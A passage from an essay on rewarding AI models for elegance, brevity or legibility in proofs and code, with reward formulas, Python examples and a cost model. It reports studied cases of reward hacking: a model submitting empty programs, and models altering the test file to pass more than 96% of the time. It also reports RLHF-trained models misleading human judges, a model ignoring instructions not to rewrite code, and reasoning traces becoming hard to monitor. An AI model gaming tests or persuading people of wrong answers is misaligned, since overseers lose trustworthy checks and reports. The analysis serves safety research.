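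Two proposed rules would partly serve both purposes. Tao suggests that authors should publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He would treat a proof that no person can explain as incomplete, even if a kernel has accepted it. DeMillo and Lipton challenge AI developers to submit an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and send somebody to explain the result, defend its definitions and answer questions from the floor. The society accepts all reasonable abstracts, so a place on the programme does not certify the result. But the audience can question whether the definitions are right, which a kernel cannot check, and a company that sends a speaker puts its reputation at risk.

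Either rule would be too strict as a condition for believing a theorem, since it would exclude results that are more certain than most published ones. It is easier to defend as a condition for publication, because it makes the producer do some of the explaining before taking up other people's time, though it would also slow the release of results. Journals could adopt such a rule, and people could still use a certified theorem before it was published.

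Understanding proofs also helps oversight indirectly, by training people to audit later results. Kontorovich could spot what was wrong with his statement about 1/N because he knew the subject well, and he had learned it largely by working through proofs. Only people with that kind of training can judge whether a new formal statement means what its authors intend. If mathematicians stop working through proofs because kernels have already accepted them, over time fewer people will be able to tell what new theorems state.

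## Whether AI should be rewarded for elegance

Tao's rule would require people to explain a result before publishing it. Developers could act earlier by training models to produce results that need less explanation. They would keep the reward for correct work and add one for elegance. This might save auditors time and help them catch mistakes, but it might also make the work less accurate or teach models to make flawed work look elegant.

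### Short, familiar or easy to check

The extra term could reward work for being short, for having a familiar structure or for being easy to check. These targets often agree, but they can also conflict. Here are three Python functions that test whether a whole number n from 1 to 1,000 is a power of two:

```
def short(n):
    return n & (n - 1) == 0

def familiar(n):
    while n % 2 == 0:
        n //= 2
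    return n == 1

def checkable(n):
    return n in {1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128, 256, 512}
```

All three are correct. The first relies on the fact that, in binary, a power of two and the number just below it never have a 1 in the same place. A programmer used to C might also suspect a bug, because C would group the same symbols differently and give wrong answers. The second uses a kind of loop that most programmers have written. The third is clumsy and fails at 1,024, but anyone who can double a number can check it.

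The same conflict arises in larger pieces of work. The edition of the Riemann proof meant for human readers has about four times as much code as the compact edition. GPT-OSS-120B's terse reasoning traces helped weak readers less than most longer traces did.

Shortness is the easiest target to measure, since a program can count tokens. A program can also measure familiarity by comparing the work with a human solution. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) uses such a comparison as one of several rewards, along with the score from Pylint, a program that checks Python code for poor style and likely mistakes.

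Ease of checking is harder to measure because it depends on the reader. *From Restructuring to Stabilization* (2026) points out that traditional readability formulas often miss this. Developers can instead train a reward model on people's judgments of code, and *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes this as a way to get more readable and idiomatic programs. But people's preferences are also unreliable. Schröppel's readers gave some solutions higher ratings even though they judged those solutions no more accurately. Counting how many planted errors readers find would measure ease of checking more directly, and prover-verifier games approximate this by using a weaker model in place of the reader.

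### Adding elegance to the reward

Let c be 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. Let q be its elegance from 0 to 1, by whichever measure the developer chooses, and λ the weight on elegance. Two simple formulas are:

```
Added:   R = c + λ·q
Gated:   R = c · (1 + λ·q)
```

With λ = 0.5, a wrong but perfectly elegant solution earns 0.5 under the first formula and nothing under the second. Rewarding elegance without correctness is worse. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviews 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code. In one, a model rewarded only for code quality learned to maximise its score by submitting empty programs or comments.

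Gating, which rewards elegance only when the answer is correct, can still lower accuracy. Suppose a brute-force method solves 80% of a type of problem with an elegance of 0.1, and a neater method solves 60% with an elegance of 0.9. If λ is the weight on elegance, their average rewards are 0.8 × (1 + 0.1λ) and 0.6 × (1 + 0.9λ). The neater method earns more once λ exceeds about 0.43, so training would favour the method that fails twice as often. A developer who wants elegance only to break ties has to keep λ small.

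### Rewarding bug fixes that look human

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, tested a gated reward for familiar structure. They trained a second model, the discriminator, to tell human solutions from those of the model in training. If a solution passed the tests, its reward was the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person had written it. Otherwise, the reward was zero. The discriminator kept learning during training, so habits that distinguished the model's solutions from human ones soon stopped being rewarded.

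They applied this to a 7-billion-parameter model, using 22,000 buggy contest programs that people had fixed. The model went from repairing 50% of test programs to 65%, which matched training for correctness alone, and its edits were about as small as people's. The model trained only for correctness tended to rewrite the program from scratch, despite instructions not to.

This is good evidence that rewarding familiar structure doesn't always reduce accuracy. A reviewer who knows the old program can probably check a small edit faster than a complete rewrite, but Damani and colleagues measured the size of the edits, not the time needed to review them. Accuracy and familiar structure also happened to be compatible here, because people usually fix bugs with small changes.

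The paper describes correctness as the primary objective, since wrong work earns nothing. But in its analysis, the average reward equals the share of solutions that pass multiplied by a measure of how closely the work resembles the human examples. A method that passes half as often could therefore earn a higher average reward if it scored more than twice as high on resemblance.

### When a less accurate solver is worth more

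Even if legibility does cost accuracy, the trade may be worthwhile. Suppose a solver is right with probability p, and a reader accepts a share r of its correct work and a share f of its wrong work. Accepting correct work gains V, accepting wrong work loses L, and rejected work is worth nothing. Then:

```
value per item = p·r·V − (1 − p)·f·L
```

The table sets V at 1. All its numbers are invented, though the accuracies resemble those in OpenAI's prover-verifier experiment.

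| Solver | p | r | f | Value per item | If L = 1 | If L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for correctness only | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.56 − 0.08L | 0.48 | −0.24 |
| Legible | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.54 − 0.04L | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Legible, but mistakes persuade | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.54 − 0.12L | 0.42 | −0.66 |

The legible solver is worth more whenever L exceeds 0.5. Readers accept its wrong work on 4% of all items, compared with 8% for the correctness-only solver, and this difference matters more as mistakes become more harmful. When a mistake does ten times as much harm as a correct result does good, using the correctness-only solver is worse than using no solver at all.

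If training also makes wrong work more persuasive, the advantage disappears. With f at 0.3, readers accept wrong work on 12% of items, and the legible solver does worse than the other solver at every value of L. The legible solver is wrong twice as often in this example, so it can come out ahead only if its readers accept wrong work less than half as often as the other solver's readers do.

Reading time can change which solver is better. If a reader spends t hours on an item and each hour is worth w, the item's value falls by w·t. With w at 0.4, if the correctness-only work takes half an hour to read and the legible work takes a quarter of an hour, the legible solver is better even when mistakes do no harm. If the legible work is longer and the times are reversed, the legible solver is better only when L exceeds 3.

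For a Lean proof of a well-vetted statement, r is close to 1 and f is close to 0 even if the proof is ugly, so the more accurate solver is the better choice. A reward for legibility is more useful when people have to find the mistakes themselves. The case for it is also stronger if a team can send rejected work to another solver, because low accuracy then does less harm than the formula suggests.

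### What readers could gain

In the model's terms, OpenAI's prover-verifier training lowered t for the contractors who read the helpful prover's solutions, and it raised r, lowered f, or both.

Elegant work may also be easier to reuse. For example, a reward for familiar structure could favour definitions that people have already audited over custom ones like those in OpenAI's August release. For a library that people intend to build on, this benefit might justify some loss of accuracy.

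Asking for better code is easier than training for it, but it doesn't seem to work well. When Kadam gave four models one attempt each, instructions to write high-quality code slightly increased the number of maintainability problems that automatic analysers found. Drawing four solutions and keeping the one with the best analyser-weighted score worked much better. On measures not used for the selection, it matched or beat each of instructions, planning, self-correction, a reviewing model and retrieval of examples in at least 13 of 16 comparisons. But selection can make code less correct, as two of the models did worse on one benchmark's hidden tests when the number of attempts grew.

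AI work may become somewhat more elegant without a specific reward for elegance. Across 13 current models, those that solved more contest problems also had far fewer maintainability problems per thousand lines of code (correlation −0.96). This doesn't show that accuracy produces clean code, because the developers of the best models may already train them to write clean code.

### When tidiness becomes the goal

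Kadam's experiments also show how rewarding tidiness can fail to produce better code. Having the models revise their code until the analysers found fewer faults removed more than 60% of the maintainability problems per thousand lines. For all four models, however, an AI judge rated the revised code lower than code picked as the best of four solutions. Two human raters also scored it slightly lower on average, by 0.14 points out of 5, but that difference was within the margin of error. Code with fewer faults generally got higher human ratings, so the fault count is a reasonable measure of quality until a system starts to optimise it.

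Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. Kadam trained two open models with a reward that combined tests and analyser scores. Faults fell by about 14 per thousand lines of code in one model and 15 in the other. However, human raters scored the trained models' solutions only 0.07 points higher than the best of four solutions from the original models, again within the margin of error. One of the trained models lost at least 7 percentage points of accuracy on an old benchmark but showed no such loss on newer contest problems, so the loss is weak evidence that the reward made the model less capable.

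Different measures of taste can also conflict. According to Kadam, rewards based only on analysers favour short or even empty programs, while AI judges tend to favour longer answers. A rising score may therefore reflect the measure's bias more than any improvement in the code.

Good style is also poor evidence that code is safe. On a set of tasks from real software projects, the strongest models' per-task pass rates were 38 to 44 percentage points lower for security tests than for ordinary tests. An auditor who checks clean code less carefully could miss a serious flaw.

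### Unfamiliar methods and cheating

A reward for familiar work can help detect cheating. In another of Damani and colleagues' experiments, a model had to combine a few whole numbers to reach a target, but it could also earn its reward by altering the file that tested its answer. The examples came from another AI model, and 10% of them included this cheat. Models trained only to pass the tests altered the file more than 96% of the time. With the gated discriminator reward, the rate was 1%, and the share of problems the model really solved rose from 20% to 60%.

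Cheating increased briefly in that run, then fell to almost nothing, probably because the discriminator learned to recognise it as the model's work once it became common. When Damani and colleagues added the two rewards instead of multiplying them, a cheating solution could still earn the reward for passing the tests.

A new and better method would also look unlike the examples. The gravitational-wave detectors that Urania designed and the radio chips that resemble QR codes would have scored badly for familiarity. In training, a familiarity reward could steer a model away from such designs before anyone had simulated or measured them, so people would never find out what they had missed.

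A reward for ease of checking is less conservative. The chessboard proof that swaps pairs of dominoes was unfamiliar, but a reader can follow it once somebody explains why the swaps must stop. Such a proof could score well with a checker even though it resembles no earlier proof.

Developers can also choose which aspects of the work must look familiar. For a story-writing task, Damani and colleagues showed the discriminator short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone. When they showed it the full stories instead, it relied heavily on length and training became less stable. In mathematics, a developer might ask for standard notation and definitions but leave the line of argument open, though nobody seems to have tested this.

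### Polish that persuades

The classic evidence on persuasion is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024), which studied ordinary training on human preferences. People had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answers to questions about reading passages, or the programs it wrote, were correct. After training with a reward based on people's preferences between chatbots, the model was no better at the tasks, but it was better at convincing people that it was right. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programs. In terms of the model above, f rose but p did not.

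Unlike OpenAI with the sneaky prover, the researchers did not ask for deception. Their reward had no separate term for correctness, so a convincing wrong answer could score as high as a right one. The study is therefore a warning about rewarding approval, but not direct evidence against a gated reward for legibility.

The later story-writing experiment shows a related effect with an AI judge. Damani and colleagues trained one model only to win comparisons with human stories. Of its stories, 30% were overwritten and more than half had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories that were ominous. This model won slightly more often than the one trained with the discriminator reward, whose stories were more varied and closer to human writing. Stories have no correct answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about hidden mistakes, but it does show that training a model to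 satisfy a judge's taste can quickly make its writing formulaic.

A gate doesn't remove the risk of persuasion either. It rewards convincing solutions only when they are correct, but if the model learns a confident, orderly manner from them, it will probably use the same manner on new problems when it is wrong. Kim and Lee's reversed reward was an attempt to prevent this. An experiment that uses only correct solutions cannot detect the problem, but developers can test for it by giving readers wrong solutions from before and after training, with the same time limit, and comparing how many they accept.

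### Private reasoning, final answers and write-ups

A developer also has to decide which text to reward. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* explains that training a model's private reasoning trace to be shorter or more readable could make it a less reliable record of how the model reached its answer.

OpenAI's stated policy is to avoid strong training pressure on a model's private reasoning. *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) recommended this and suggested using a separate model to summarise the reasoning for users. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (2026) repeated the commitment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the ability to monitor reasoning among the company's core research goals, but also reports that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Avoiding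 training pressure on reasoning may not keep it readable, since *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) found that readability can deteriorate when training rewards only task success.

Similarly, Anthropic reported in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model's reasoning had become illegible in a few training environments. The worst was a card puzzle, where the model filled long passages with invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emojis. It typically returned to more ordinary language just before using a tool or answering a person. Since a model can give a readable answer after strange reasoning, developers who want readable answers don't necessarily have to train the reasoning.

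Keeping private reasoning out of reward calculations takes some care in practice. According to Webull, Anthropic estimated that it had leaked into them in at least 2.7% of training episodes for Mythos 5 and its sister model Fable 5. Anthropic aims to cut this to less than 0.1%, which implies that it regards the leaks as errors.

Some researchers do include reasoning in the reward. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) describes Posterior-GRPO, a method that scores the quality of a model's reasoning but rewards it only when the resulting code works. The model earns nothing for good reasoning that leads to broken code, but the method still trains the reasoning directly, which OpenAI advises against.

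Rewarding the final answer avoids most of this conflict. In the bug-fixing experiment, Damani and colleagues removed the model's reasoning before the discriminator saw the solution, so the model could reason in any way that helped. It was rewarded only for code that worked and looked human. This may be one reason it lost no accuracy, unlike OpenAI's helpful prover. Companies have published much less about whether they reward final answers for being easy to check.

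The other option is to leave the solver unchanged and reward a second model for writing up its work, as Kim and Lee's translator does. In the invented example, suppose a write-up gave readers of the correctness-only solver's work the same r and f as the legible solver, 0.9 and 0.1. The value would be 0.72 − 0.02L, which is better than either solver alone at every L. If the write-up instead made mistakes so persuasive that f rose to 0.6, it would improve on the original solver only when L was below 4, so the quality of the translation matters most when mistakes do the most harm.

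A write-up is also more useful for proofs than for code. A mathematician who has a clear account of a proof may never need the ugly version again. A programmer usually has to edit the program itself, which is still tangled even if the write-up explains it clearly. For code that people will maintain, it makes more sense to reward elegance in the final program, or to have a second model reorganise it and then run the tests again.
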